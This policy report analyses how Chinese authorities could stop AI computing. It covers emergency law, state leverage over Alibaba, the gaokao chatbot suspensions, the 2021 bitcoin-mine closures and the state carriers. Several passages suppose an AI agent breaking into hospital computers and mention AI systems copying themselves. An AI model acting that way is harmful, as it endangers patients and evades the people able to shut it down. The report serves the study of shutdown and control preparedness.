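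Chinese leaders have also considered larger AI emergencies. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should set up systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" (quoted in Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Two months earlier, the national emergency plan had put AI security on a monitoring list with earthquakes and infectious diseases. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued that plan jointly, according to Chinascope's *The CCP Published “National Emergency Response Plan for Sudden Incidents”*, so it carries great weight with officials even though it is not a statute.

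TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, provides more detailed guidance. In December 2024 it gave the public two weeks to comment on a draft emergency guide for generative AI services. The draft graded incidents by business losses, harm to society, and effects on operations and data, according to Digital Policy Alert (2024). TC260 issued the final guide in September 2025. Zhang and colleagues still think China's mechanisms for preparing for an AI emergency are underdeveloped. They propose that companies suspend access to critically dangerous models and that computing providers watch for AI systems copying themselves.

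TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in the same month. The framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, to guard against loss of control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would. They cite its standards for labelling AI-generated content, which took effect within months. China has moved more slowly towards binding rules on stopping AI. In May 2026 a TC260 document told service providers to establish emergency intervention mechanisms, but Perez classes it as non-binding too.

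Standards for AI agents may come next. A 90-page TC260 report lists 11 threats from agents and includes "system intervention mechanisms" among its measures, according to AI Safety in China. It proposes eight new standards and prioritizes six of them for the next one to two years. The first is likely to be a general security framework, so a detailed standard for interrupting an agent could take longer.

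China has no national AI law. Three groups of legal scholars had proposed one by April 2026, but two articles in state media that month argued against it, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe". The government now seems to favour a law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised faster work on a basic and comprehensive AI law and on legislation covering data, computing power and algorithms. People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that three days later the legislature ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Ratification was a diplomatic step and created no shutdown powers.

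### Does the statute matter?

The Party can direct companies without citing any of these articles, and there is good evidence for the view that the law is just paperwork. The authorities cut off Xinjiang before the legislature wrote Article 60. The committee report that Geopolitechs translated gives the need to implement decisions of the Party's Central Committee as the first reason for the 2025 amendment, and the amended law places cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership.

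Officials also intervene in AI without emergency orders. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators quickly restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The CAC has also informally told technology firms to stop buying certain American chips. The Party's leaders could probably shut down a data centre even if the Cybersecurity Law did not authorise it.

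But the leaders can't decide anything until they know about a problem, and the first people to deal with a fast-moving AI incident would be an engineer on shift and perhaps a provincial official. The law matters more to these people than to the leaders. It requires operators to name someone responsible for cybersecurity and prepare an emergency plan, and operators of critical infrastructure must also hold regular drills. An engineer who has practised a shutdown and knows who can approve it will probably act faster than one who has to guess what the leaders want.

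The law also determines who must approve a shutdown and who takes the blame. A provincial leader who wants to cut off a region must first wait for the State Council's approval, but can cite that approval afterwards. Officials who neglect their duties or abuse their powers face disciplinary action under Article 74. Companies face the heaviest security fines when critical infrastructure stops working, so a cautious manager has a reason to keep the machines on until someone senior orders a shutdown in writing.

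The Chinese state could almost certainly stop a data centre, though the law is poor evidence of this. The law is more useful for predicting who would act first and how long they might hesitate.

### The hospital attack, moved to Inner Mongolia

Suppose the 200-megawatt site from the Texas example is in Inner Mongolia, and an AI agent there starts breaking into hospital computers in another province. Chinese officials would have a much easier legal case than American ones. The attack is a cybersecurity incident, so they could use Article 57 immediately. The order could come from the cyberspace, telecoms or police authorities, which share responsibility under the law, although they might first have to agree on which of them was in charge.

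Staff at the model company or the cloud company would carry out the instruction. With the right software, they could stop the agent within minutes of receiving a clear one. Most of the delay would come from tracing the attack to the site and finding an official willing to give the instruction, and the law sets no deadline for either. If the companies could not stop the agent, the State Council could approve cutting the area's communications, which the carriers would then do. This would protect the hospitals from that site but leave the agent running.

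The Cybersecurity Law, unlike the American bill, gives the companies no formal procedure for asking officials to reconsider an emergency order. They could sue later under China's general administrative law, but a lawsuit does not normally suspend an order. In practice, the officials who gave the order or their superiors would decide when the machines could restart.

The law would help officials much less if they only suspected that a model being trained at the site was dangerous. They could summon the company's head under Article 58, but the company could reply that no network was at risk.

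## Alibaba and other private Chinese platforms: party committees, golden shares and the exam-week suspensions

If Chinese officials ordered a stop under the Cybersecurity Law, a company's own staff would usually have to carry it out. Staff at a state-owned company answer to managers the state has appointed, but Alibaba's staff do not. Alibaba began as an online marketplace in 1999. It now runs China's largest cloud and develops Qwen, a family of AI models with a chatbot of the same name. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and a group of senior managers called the Alibaba Partnership has the right to nominate most of the board.

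The state therefore cannot replace Alibaba's directors by voting its shares. It has other forms of leverage over the company, some much closer to the cloud control plane than others.

### A 1% stake in video and browsers

Britain used golden shares in the 1980s to keep a veto over companies it was privatising, as von Carnap explains in *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (2025). Xi Jinping endorsed a Chinese version in 2013, and in 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) told online news providers to adopt it. The aim was to let large media companies raise private money while keeping them under the state's influence.

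In January 2023, a fund belonging to the CAC obtained 1% of Guangzhou Antler Information Technology, an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), which traces such stakes through Chinese corporate records. The CAC used the stake to tighten its control over content on Youku, a video-streaming service, and UCWeb, a web browser. The subsidiary also gained a new director, Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a mid-level CAC official.

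The exact rights attached to the Guangzhou stake are not public. More is known about ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the Doubao chatbot. A CAC-linked company bought 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance in April 2021. The subsidiary's charter gives the state's director, Wu Shugang, a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the allocation of profits. Wu also has a vote on the group's top three executives and their pay. That vote gives executives good reason to listen to him, but the charter does not let him instruct engineers. Other companies may have conceded less. Kuaishou, a video company in which Beijing's television station took 1%, has said that the broadcaster has no veto over its business.

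No public record shows a golden share in Alibaba's cloud company. However, von Carnap's list of confirmed cases includes the parent, Alibaba Group Holding, as well as the Guangzhou subsidiary, without giving the size of the stake or any rights attached to it. Special rights in the parent would matter far more than rights in the subsidiary, because the parent controls the cloud company. But a company listed in New York would normally have to disclose such rights to investors, so the entry is weak evidence that they exist. Sayari notes that the state has so far concentrated on media and content companies but could extend golden shares to other industries.

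### Seven thousand party members

Party cells reach far more of Alibaba than the golden share does. According to von Carnap, the company had 200 cells by 2018, and their more than 7,000 members made up roughly a tenth of its workforce. Private companies across China had 1.6 million cells by 2023, according to official figures, and experts estimate that nearly every technology company has at least one.

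The formal powers of a company's party organisation depend on who owns the company. Under the Party's constitution, the committee in a state-owned enterprise discusses and decides major questions. The party organisation in a private company has a weaker role, in which it guides and supervises the firm in obeying the law, leads the trade union and promotes the firm's healthy development. Von Carnap describes party cells that check compliance, give political training and police loyalty, and says some are also used to steer executives' decisions.

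Company charters are one test of whether the Party has more power in private firms than its constitution suggests. From 2015 the Party pressed state-owned enterprises to write its role into their charters. Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt, in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling?* (2021), studied the amendments that companies on China's mainland stock exchanges adopted over the next three years. Most state-owned enterprises complied, though their clauses varied widely. Private companies did not have to amend their charters, and only a small minority did. Those with political connections were more likely to do so, and they tended to choose symbolic clauses over ones that gave the Party a say in decisions or appointments. Most of these private companies' amendments look more like a display of loyalty than a transfer of control.

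The study does not cover Alibaba's parent because it is a Cayman Islands company listed abroad. The findings make a hidden formal veto less likely, but charters do not record private conversations, and an influential party secretary could still phone the chief executive.

A party committee's influence within a company depends largely on what other job its secretary holds. According to Sayari, ByteDance's party secretary, Zhang Fuping, is also its editor-in-chief, so he could give staff party instructions about content as their boss. There is no public evidence of a similar dual appointment in Alibaba's cloud operations. Some of Alibaba's thousands of party members presumably work there, but there is no known case of a party cell telling engineers to switch something off.

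### What regulators can take away

Regulators have more power over Alibaba because it needs their permission to operate legally. A company needs a telecoms licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) to sell cloud computing in China, and it generally has to register a public chatbot with the CAC. If Alibaba lost its telecoms licence, it could no longer legally sell cloud services, but the machines would still run until Alibaba's staff turned them off.

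Regulators have already forced the group to accept very large losses. In November 2020 they halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest in history. Jack Ma, who founded both companies, had just criticised financial regulators in a speech, and he disappeared from public view for about three months. The following April, regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.7 billion), as Nye and Sun recount in *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment* (2026). The company publicly accepted the fine. This is good evidence that Alibaba will not fight the state even when billions are at stake. It is weaker evidence about an emergency shutdown, since the stock exchange could stop the sale without help from Ant's engineers.

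Private companies sometimes ignore official wishes. The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in June 2021 despite Chinese regulators' misgivings. Within days the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app. New customers could not sign up, but Didi's servers kept running and people who already had the app could still book rides. A year later the CAC fined Didi 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and accused it of "feigning compliance while acting in opposition", in Nye and Sun's translation.

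The best-known sanction against Alibaba's cloud business came in December 2021, when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information about cyber threats. The suspension concerned a flaw in Log4j, a free program that a huge number of other programs use to record their activity. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found that attackers could exploit the flaw to run commands on other people's machines. The company told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, on 24 November, but it did not tell MIIT, which learned of the flaw from another source on 9 December.

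Since September 2021, a rule has required providers of network products to report flaws in those products to MIIT within two days. Alibaba said it had not realised how serious the problem was and promised to improve, although it might have argued that the flaw was in somebody else's software.

The suspension embarrassed Alibaba but did it little other harm, and its cloud customers kept their service. The delay in telling MIIT matters more for an AI emergency than the penalty does, because for fifteen days a private cloud company knew about one of the worst software flaws in years and its regulator did not. Officials would probably depend on Alibaba again to tell them if an AI agent began misbehaving on its servers, although the company now has a stronger reason to do so promptly.

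### A meeting with Xi and 380 billion yuan

The government and the platforms reconciled after the fines. On 17 February 2025, Xi Jinping met leading private entrepreneurs, including Jack Ma, in Beijing and told them to "unify thinking and action" with the Party. A week later, Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $55 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

Nye and Sun see Alibaba's three-year spending plan as an example of "proactive alignment", in which companies adopt the leadership's goals before being ordered to. The timing fits, but Alibaba can hardly have drawn up the plan in a week, and it had commercial reasons to invest. The Chinese company DeepSeek had set off a rush into AI with a new model that January. By autumn Alibaba's cloud revenue was growing by 34%, and its managers said they could not install AI servers fast enough to meet customers' orders.

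Nye and Sun have better evidence that the industry depends on the state for money. They attribute a substantial part of the demand for Alibaba's servers to the public sector and state-linked companies. Local governments also pay other AI companies' computing bills. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 6 billion yuan in computing vouchers, which cover up to the full rental cost for qualifying companies. Officials could punish a cloud company by taking such business elsewhere, but that would take months.

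If public bodies rent servers from Alibaba, the state also depends on the company, and officials who shut down a whole Alibaba data centre could disrupt their own services. They would have good reason to ask for one customer to be cut off instead, which would require Alibaba's engineers.

### Chatbots that stopped for the exams

No public record shows any of these levers being used to stop AI computing. The closest thing to a test of many companies at once came during the *gaokao*, the university entrance exam that some 13 million people take each June. In both 2025 and 2026, China's main chatbots refused to help with exam questions while the exam was under way.

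The 2025 exam period ran from 7 to 10 June. Ding (2025), in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*, found that companies had restricted the use of photographs in particular, since a cheat would most likely photograph the paper. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) gives further details of each app that year. For 2026, 伍 and 霍 (2026), in *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, tested four chatbots outside an exam site in Shenzhen. 张, 林 and 张 (2026), writing for Shandong's state broadcaster in *科技向善，高考期间AI被“上锁”*, name other chatbots that limited or suspended some exam functions.

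| App | Company | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Tongyi) | Alibaba | Photo answers closed in exam hours; other pictures still worked | Refused a mock paper after the exam began |
| Quark | Alibaba | Question answering closed in exam hours; general image recognition still worked | No test reported |
| Doubao | ByteDance | Rejected photos of exam questions; accepted landscapes | Refused a mock paper at 8:30 a.m. |
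| Yuanbao | Tencent | Photo recognition off in exam hours | Refused a mock paper after the exam began |
| Kimi | Moonshot | Refused all pictures in exam hours | Some exam functions limited or suspended |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Also refused some text about the exam | Refused a mock paper after the exam began |
| Wenxin | Baidu | No test reported | Some exam functions limited or suspended |

The restrictions followed the exam timetable. On the first day, candidates sit Chinese from 9 to 11:30 a.m. and mathematics from 3 to 5 p.m. Doubao was already refusing the mock paper half an hour before the morning session, and it displayed a notice that the function would return after each exam. In both years, the companies' engineers therefore had to turn features off and on repeatedly.

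Users got different explanations for the suspensions. In 2025, Yuanbao and Kimi users saw messages that the function was unavailable "to ensure the fairness of the college entrance examinations". At least one notice attributed a closure to unspecified "relevant requirements". In 2026, 伍 and 霍 sent Doubao the same picture from two phones. The iPhone showed the fairness explanation, while the Huawei phone showed only that the image was unacceptable and the upload had failed.

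DeepSeek imposed the strictest exam-week limits in 2025, according to *China's Gaokao Puts Domestic AI Models to the Test* (zhangxinyue, 2025). Yet neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot appears among von Carnap's confirmed or rumoured golden-share cases, so the state evidently did not need one to get this kind of cooperation.

### Did anyone order it?

No written order to the AI companies has come to light for either year. 邢 (2026) presents the restrictions as industry self-discipline in *高考AI“限时静音”背后*, a commentary on the state portal China.com.cn. 张 and colleagues call the restrictions an industry consensus but also describe a collective "braking" that runs from government regulators to the platforms. They cite a document in which the education ministry and four other bodies demanded measures against cheating with AI.

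Events in spring 2026 suggest that officials at least made their wishes clear. On 21 April the education ministry held a video conference on exam security with other agencies, including the CAC and the police ministry, as Zou reports in *Education ministry calls for safe, fair college entrance examination* (2026). The agencies promised to crack down on high-tech cheating.

On 26 May, Red Star News asked several AI companies about their plans for exam week. A Doubao representative said the app would suspend photo-based problem-solving, but that official notices had not yet arrived. Baidu's business division had received no directive either. An iFlytek representative had seen no concrete instructions but thought all the major models would probably impose some limits. Three days later, state television reported that every major platform it had contacted would apply special controls, according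 to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026).

The Doubao representative seems to have expected a notice, so officials may have sent one privately between 26 and 29 May. The companies may also not have needed one, because they had imposed the same limits a year earlier, they knew what the ministries wanted, and none would want to be the one whose chatbot helped someone cheat. An industry insider told zhangxinyue that the 2025 restrictions were "a governance decision" and a deliberate downgrade, but did not say whose decision it was.

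The apps' limits differed, which is evidence against a detailed common order. In 2025, Kimi refused every picture, while Doubao blocked exam questions but accepted pictures of landscapes. 时代周报's *1290万考生迎高考* (2026) reports that limits also varied by company that year. If officials did issue an instruction, they probably specified the result and left the method to each company.

The published law does not settle whether companies had to suspend AI features during the exams. A 凤凰网 report on the 2026 exams cites the rules on deep synthesis, meaning content that AI generates or alters, which forbid anyone to use such services to harm the public interest. That rule is too general to require a company to turn off a particular feature at nine in the morning.

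### An easy test

The restrictions did not stop every use of AI. In *AI Silenced for Gaokao in China... But There's a Catch*, Jiang (2025) found a gap in DeepSeek's filter that year. In *大厂AI，激战高考*, 王 (2026) reports that users could still type questions and identify everyday pictures in 2026. DeepSeek had also published its models for anyone to download, so limits in its own app could not affect copies running on other people's computers.

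The chatbot limits were an extra precaution for the exam, so small gaps in them hardly mattered. Candidates could not take phones into the hall, and officials used metal detectors and signal blockers against hidden devices. In an emergency involving a dangerous AI system, a gap of the same size could make a suspension ineffective, especially if the system was searching for one.

The companies also gave up very little, losing one kind of request for a few hours a day. The loudest complaints in 2025 came from university students who wanted AI's help with their own finals. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu were competing to advise the exam candidates on which universities to apply to. 王 describes a new Tencent adviser and a free service from Alibaba's Quark, both launched for the 2026 exam season. Those companies had a commercial interest in looking responsible to candidates and their parents.

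The companies also didn't have to act quickly, because the exam dates are known months ahead and by 2026 the engineers could reuse the previous year's preparations. No company is known to have refused, so it is impossible to tell how officials would have responded or how long they would have needed to overcome a refusal.

The companies filtered requests and kept the models running. A filter is well suited to blocking photos of exam papers, but it would do little to stop an agent that already has its instructions and nothing to stop a model still in training. There is no sign that Alibaba cut off business customers who use Qwen through its cloud or shut down any server halls.

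Even so, the exams are evidence of coordination, because rival companies with different owners restricted the same kind of request during the same hours two years in a row, with no known public dispute. American officials had a harder time five days after the 2026 exams began, when they asked Anthropic by phone to withdraw Fable 5 and it refused. The comparison overstates China's advantage, because the White House wanted a company to withdraw its best product from everyone indefinitely. The Ant case suggests that a Chinese company would probably accept even that, but no Chinese AI company has publicly faced such a demand.

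### An order to Alibaba Cloud

If the agent attacking hospitals ran on servers rented from Alibaba Cloud, the order to shut it down would most likely come from MIIT, the CAC or the police. A senior party official might call before any formal document arrived. Officials could cite the duty to contain a cybersecurity incident. The 1% stake in Guangzhou and the party committee might help them find a sympathetic person inside the company, but neither gives them a documented right to command the cloud's engineers.

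Alibaba's engineers would stop the agent through the control plane. Its reach was partly visible in November 2023, when a fault in the system that checks customers' access keys disrupted Alibaba Cloud services in many regions at once for about three hours, but most rented servers kept running. The engineers would therefore have to shut down the agent's servers as well as lock out its owner. That should take minutes once they know which customer to cut off and have permission to do it. No public record shows how long such an order takes to carry out, and the exam restrictions are no guide because the companies had weeks to prepare.

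Alibaba could ask for the order in writing, dispute its scope or offer to block one account instead of a whole data hall. It is unlikely to refuse outright after what happened to Ant and Didi. The state's informal influence may also reach Alibaba's data centres outside the territory the Cybersecurity Law covers, because executives in China oversee those too. It is not known how officials and staff in those countries would respond. On the mainland, Alibaba would probably wait for official approval before restarting the servers, even if it had shut them down on its own initiative.

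## China's closure of bitcoin mines in 2021: a national order to stop computing

In 2021, Chinese officials closed bitcoin mines across the country, mainly by cutting off their electricity. There is no public record of officials shutting down an AI data centre in China.

Bitcoin miners fill warehouses with specialised computers that repeatedly guess at a number. The first miner to find it adds the next batch of transactions to bitcoin's public ledger and earns new bitcoins. Outsiders can estimate how many guesses the world's miners make each second, called the hash rate, from how often new batches are added, so they can measure a large shutdown without anyone's permission.

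### From a committee in Beijing to the power companies

The closures started before the central government called for them. Inner Mongolia, a coal-rich northern region, had missed its target for reducing energy use, and in late February 2021 its planning commission published a draft plan to close every mine by the end of April, according to Caixin's *Bitcoin Mining’s Days Are Numbered in One China Province* (2021). Three regional agencies issued the final notice on 9 March, as China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021) reports. Some mines evidently stayed open past the deadline, since the region set up a platform in May for the public to report them.

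*Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (State Council of China, 2021) reports that Vice-Premier Liu He chaired a meeting of the State Council's Financial Stability and Development Committee on 21 May. The committee promised to "crack down on bitcoin mining and trading behaviour". *China to crack down on mining of cryptocurrencies* (South China Morning Post) notes that China's cabinet had never targeted miners before. Over the next four weeks, provincial and local officials set deadlines and drew up lists of sites to carry out the promise.

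| Date in 2021 | Who gave the order | Who had to carry it out | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Three Inner Mongolia agencies | Local authorities | About seven weeks |
| 21 May | State Council committee | Provincial governments | No deadline |
| 9 June | Changji prefecture, Xinjiang | Officials at one industrial park | Until 2 p.m. that day |
| 9 June | Qinghai province | Local officials | No deadline reported |
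| 18 June | Sichuan's planning commission and energy bureau | State-owned power companies | Two days for 26 named sites |
| 24 September | National planning commission and ten other bodies | Local governments and power companies | No single deadline |

Four days after the committee met, Inner Mongolia proposed penalties for miners and the businesses that served them. Caixin's *Walls Close In on Cryptocurrency Miners in Inner Mongolia* (2021) describes the draft. A telecoms or internet company that mined would lose its licence. Data centres, industrial parks and private power plants would face severe punishment if they hid mines or closed them too slowly. The planning commission would alert anti-corruption investigators to officials who helped miners.

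The Xinjiang order covered Zhundong, an industrial park that generates its own electricity from coal. The order set a 2 p.m. deadline, according to The Block's *Some bitcoin miners in Xinjiang ordered to shut down* (2021). The central government had reprimanded Xinjiang and Qinghai in May for missing their energy targets, according to Sixth Tone's *China’s Crypto Crackdown Spreads to Qinghai and Xinjiang*, so their leaders had a reason of their own to act quickly.

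Sichuan's order is the best documented. Early in June the province's energy bureau called in the state-owned power companies and asked how many mines they supplied. On Friday 18 June the bureau and the provincial planning commission told those companies to cut off 26 named sites by Sunday, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply*. The Sichuan branch of State Grid, the country's main electricity company, had to carry out the order. Ye and Feng, in *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop*, add that the planners would supervise the closures, track electricity use and report daily. Power companies had until 25 June to check their other customers, and had to immediately cut off any mine they found. A former miner told AFP that they had "closed everything", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown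 on crypto mining* (2021).

Most of the 26 sites had registered with the government. They had moved into industrial zones that Sichuan created to use up surplus hydropower in the rainy season, and they paid a premium for a stable supply. The power companies therefore knew exactly where the sites were, and the companies that had cooperated with the authorities lost their power first. The Block expected the order to work less well on mines that bought electricity directly from small private hydropower plants.

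National rules followed on 24 September. The central bank and nine other bodies published a notice, mainly about trading, that declared all virtual-currency business illegal, as Xinhua's *China to tighten rules on virtual currency trading, speculation* (2021) reports. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and ten other bodies published a separate notice on mining. It barred power plants, including small hydropower stations, from supplying miners through the grid or private lines, and barred mines from posing as data centres, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). Mines that had not yet closed had to pay an electricity surcharge, which Sichuan set at 2 yuan per kilowatt-hour, roughly three times the normal commercial price.

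### Measuring the shutdown from outside

Mining machines stopped quickly after the Sichuan order. By the next day, three of the five largest mining pools, groups of miners who combine their guesses and share the rewards, had lost 10% to 22% of their hash rate, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge* (2021).

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, estimates where the world's bitcoin mining takes place. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), by the centre's digital assets lead, puts the fall in the global hash rate in June 2021 at 38%. The hash rate reached its low point on 27 June, according to the centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). That was 37 days after the committee's statement and nine days after Sichuan's order.

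China's share of world mining had been falling well before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). The Cambridge data then show practically no mining in China in July and August. Its share jumped to 22.3% in September and was still 21.1% in January 2022.

The zero and the jump are both probably inaccurate. The centre relies on a few mining pools to report where their members connect from, and in mid-2021 four pools with about 37% of the network's computing power took part. A miner who connects through a virtual private network (VPN) or another relay appears to be wherever the relay is. In the August data, Ireland and Germany each had more than 4% of world mining, although the researchers knew of no significant mines in either country.

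The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could have built so many hidden mines in China within a month. It thinks many miners never stopped, but hid behind foreign relays over the summer and switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer, since a slow connection can make a miner lose the reward. The world's total mining power supports this explanation, as it rose by only about 16 exahashes per second between August and September (an exahash is a quintillion guesses), while China's recorded total rose by 30.

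The global hash rate is better evidence of the shutdown, because miners who hide their location with a VPN still count towards it. If China still had 46% of world mining when the June closures began, and miners elsewhere had changed nothing, a 38% fall would mean that about a sixth of China's capacity kept running. Neither assumption is quite right, since Inner Mongolia had probably closed some mines already and American miners were adding machines. But false locations could not explain so large a fall, so most of China's mining must have stopped within weeks.

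### Leaving the country or going underground

Chinese miners were used to moving, since every year they took machines from Xinjiang to Sichuan for the rainy season, when hydropower was cheap. During the 2020 season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61%. In 2021 many miners left the country instead. Between April and August the American share of world mining rose from 16.8% to 35.4% and Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%, although these shares rose partly because the collapse in China shrank the world total. Beijing's order removed a large amount of computing from China, but by 21 December, after about six months, the global hash rate had almost returned to its level before the ban.

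Miners who stayed in China spread their machines over small, scattered sites and looked for electricity from outside the grid. Some local governments were not eager to find them. Fortune (2021) reported during the crackdown that remote areas had welcomed mining for the revenue it brought in. Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) reports that the city of Ya'an promised the province it would root out mining within a year, one day before Sichuan gave power companies two days to act.

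Beijing put pressure on these officials but also offered their provinces compensation. Under the September notice, banning new mines became one of the criteria for judging how well local governments saved energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). In November the Party expelled Xiao Yi, a senior official from Jiangxi province, and its anti-corruption agency cited his support for mining, as CoinDesk's *China’s NDRC to Consider Punitive Electricity Prices for Crypto Mines* (2021) reports. Provinces were due to get new data centres to make up for the lost revenue, according to Central Banking's *China abandons cryptocurrencies under the PBoC (this time it’s for real)*.

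*More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) quotes an NDRC spokeswoman who named state-owned entities among the main targets in November 2021. State ownership had evidently not been enough to make them stop mining. In 2022 Shanghai's economic and planning commissions told every data-centre operator in the city to check its own sites and customers for mining and to sign a pledge. Operators who broke it would face higher electricity prices and damage to their official credit record.

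### Miners return, and so do inspectors

By the end of October 2025 China had about 14% of world mining, the third-largest share, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). The estimate comes from Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor. That share is about 145 exahashes per second, according to Particle News' *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power*. This is almost five times what Cambridge recorded in September 2021, though newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity. Luxor combines data from pools with machine sales and software use, so VPNs should distort its figures less.

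A 2025 University of Cambridge survey found that 75.4% of reported mining was in the United States. The survey is a poor measure of China's share because it covered 49 companies that chose to answer, and illegal miners in Xinjiang were unlikely to be among them.

LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reports that miners have returned to take advantage of cheap electricity and a boom in data-centre building in energy-rich provinces. If so, the data centres meant to replace mining may have contributed to its return.

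Officials tried again in late 2025. On 28 November the central bank met a dozen other bodies to discuss speculation in virtual currencies (People's Bank of China, *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading*, 2025). Two weeks later an employee of Nano Labs, a chip company, posted that at least 400,000 machines had gone off and the global hash rate had dropped by 100 exahashes per second. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) cites industry sources who confirmed a shutdown of about that size, one of whom said the central government had started the inspections. A drop in the global hash rate can show that machines have stopped but not where, and *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) compared the figures pool by pool. Most of the drop came from two pools that mainly serve North American miners, and only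 about 20 exahashes came from China.

On 6 February 2026 eight agencies issued a notice replacing the one that ten bodies had issued in 2021, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026). The new notice directs the NDRC and provincial governments to close existing mines, prevent new ones and restrict sales of mining machines, according to CryptoSlate (2026), so some mines evidently remained more than four years after the ban.

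### AI clusters are easier to find and harder to give up

Bitcoin mining machines work independently and exchange very little data, so a miner can scatter thousands of them among sheds and small power stations. The chips that train a large AI model have to exchange data constantly over fast links, so companies keep them together in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Officials presumably know where most of these buildings are, so they could order a shutdown by calling a few cloud companies instead of searching the countryside for machines.

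Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training one. Small models fit on a single server, and Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download some of their models. If Beijing banned the use of such models, it would probably face the same evasion it faced with bitcoin mining. A ban on training the largest models would be much easier to enforce.

Electricity is also a weaker point of control over AI than over bitcoin mining. Mines rarely have the backup generators that would keep an AI data centre running, because they lose only some earnings when the power is interrupted. A mine also has only one purpose, so shutting it down does not cut off other customers.

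The largest difference between bitcoin mining and AI is how much the government wants the computing. In its 2021 notice, the government said mining contributed little to the economy and told officials to distinguish it from cloud computing and big data, which they should support. AI is a national priority, and cities such as Shanghai subsidise the computing it needs. Leaders might therefore hesitate much longer before closing AI sites, and local officials would have more revenue to lose. Although the mining ban is good evidence that the state can close many sites in a few weeks, it gives little reason to expect that the state would do the same to AI.

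A national halt to AI would also be harder to check from abroad. Chinese companies already use foreign data centres, so some work could continue elsewhere, and AI has no public measure of computing like bitcoin's hash rate. A foreign government verifying a Chinese pause would need inspections or indirect signs such as electricity use.

### Two days' notice

A State Council committee started the national crackdown, but provincial and local officials decided which sites to close and when. They relied on policy notices, which rank below statutes and formal regulations, rather than the emergency powers in the Cybersecurity Law. The State Council could start an AI shutdown in the same way, with the NDRC or the industry ministry writing the detailed instructions. Cloud companies would then have to do most of what power companies did in 2021.

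Miners had no effective way to refuse. They could hide or leave, and sympathetic local officials could delay, but the courts supported the ban and declared mining contracts void on the grounds that mining wasted energy and harmed the public interest. After one such case, a Beijing court wrote to Sichuan's planning commission, and the mines involved were soon demolished. Only the central government could have reversed the policy, and it renewed the ban in 2026. A large AI company would have more influence in Beijing than the miners did, though probably no better chance in court.

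Sichuan set a two-day deadline for closing 26 bitcoin mines, which is the best available guide to how fast a province can act once it has a list of sites. No public record shows when each site actually shut down, and the province had already spent part of June preparing the order. If an AI agent were attacking hospitals, two days would be far too slow, and officials would have to call the company running the servers.

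## China's state telecom carriers and chip firms: building, supplying and directing the machines

Chinese officials who contact a data-centre operator may be dealing with a manager who owes the job to the Communist Party. The state-owned enterprises China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom carry nearly all of the country's phone and internet traffic. They also sell cloud computing, and China Telecom alone reported cloud revenue of about 114 billion yuan ($17 billion) for 2024. The three carriers are also among China's largest data-centre landlords, and their tenants include private technology companies.

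At its own sites, a state carrier runs the cloud control plane, the building and the network connection. Alibaba runs its cloud and many of its buildings but depends on the carriers for the links between them. Some local governments have pushed public-sector work towards state clouds. In 2021 the city of Tianjin told the companies it controlled to move their data off private clouds such as Alibaba's and Tencent's by the following autumn.

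### Executives the Party can move overnight

The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, a body under China's cabinet, holds the state's shares in the carriers' parent groups. These parents control companies listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai. China Mobile's parent, for example, owns about 70% of its listed company. In 2017 China Unicom's Shanghai-listed company sold shares to Tencent, Alibaba and others, which cut the parent's stake to about 37%, but state investors also bought shares and the government kept control.

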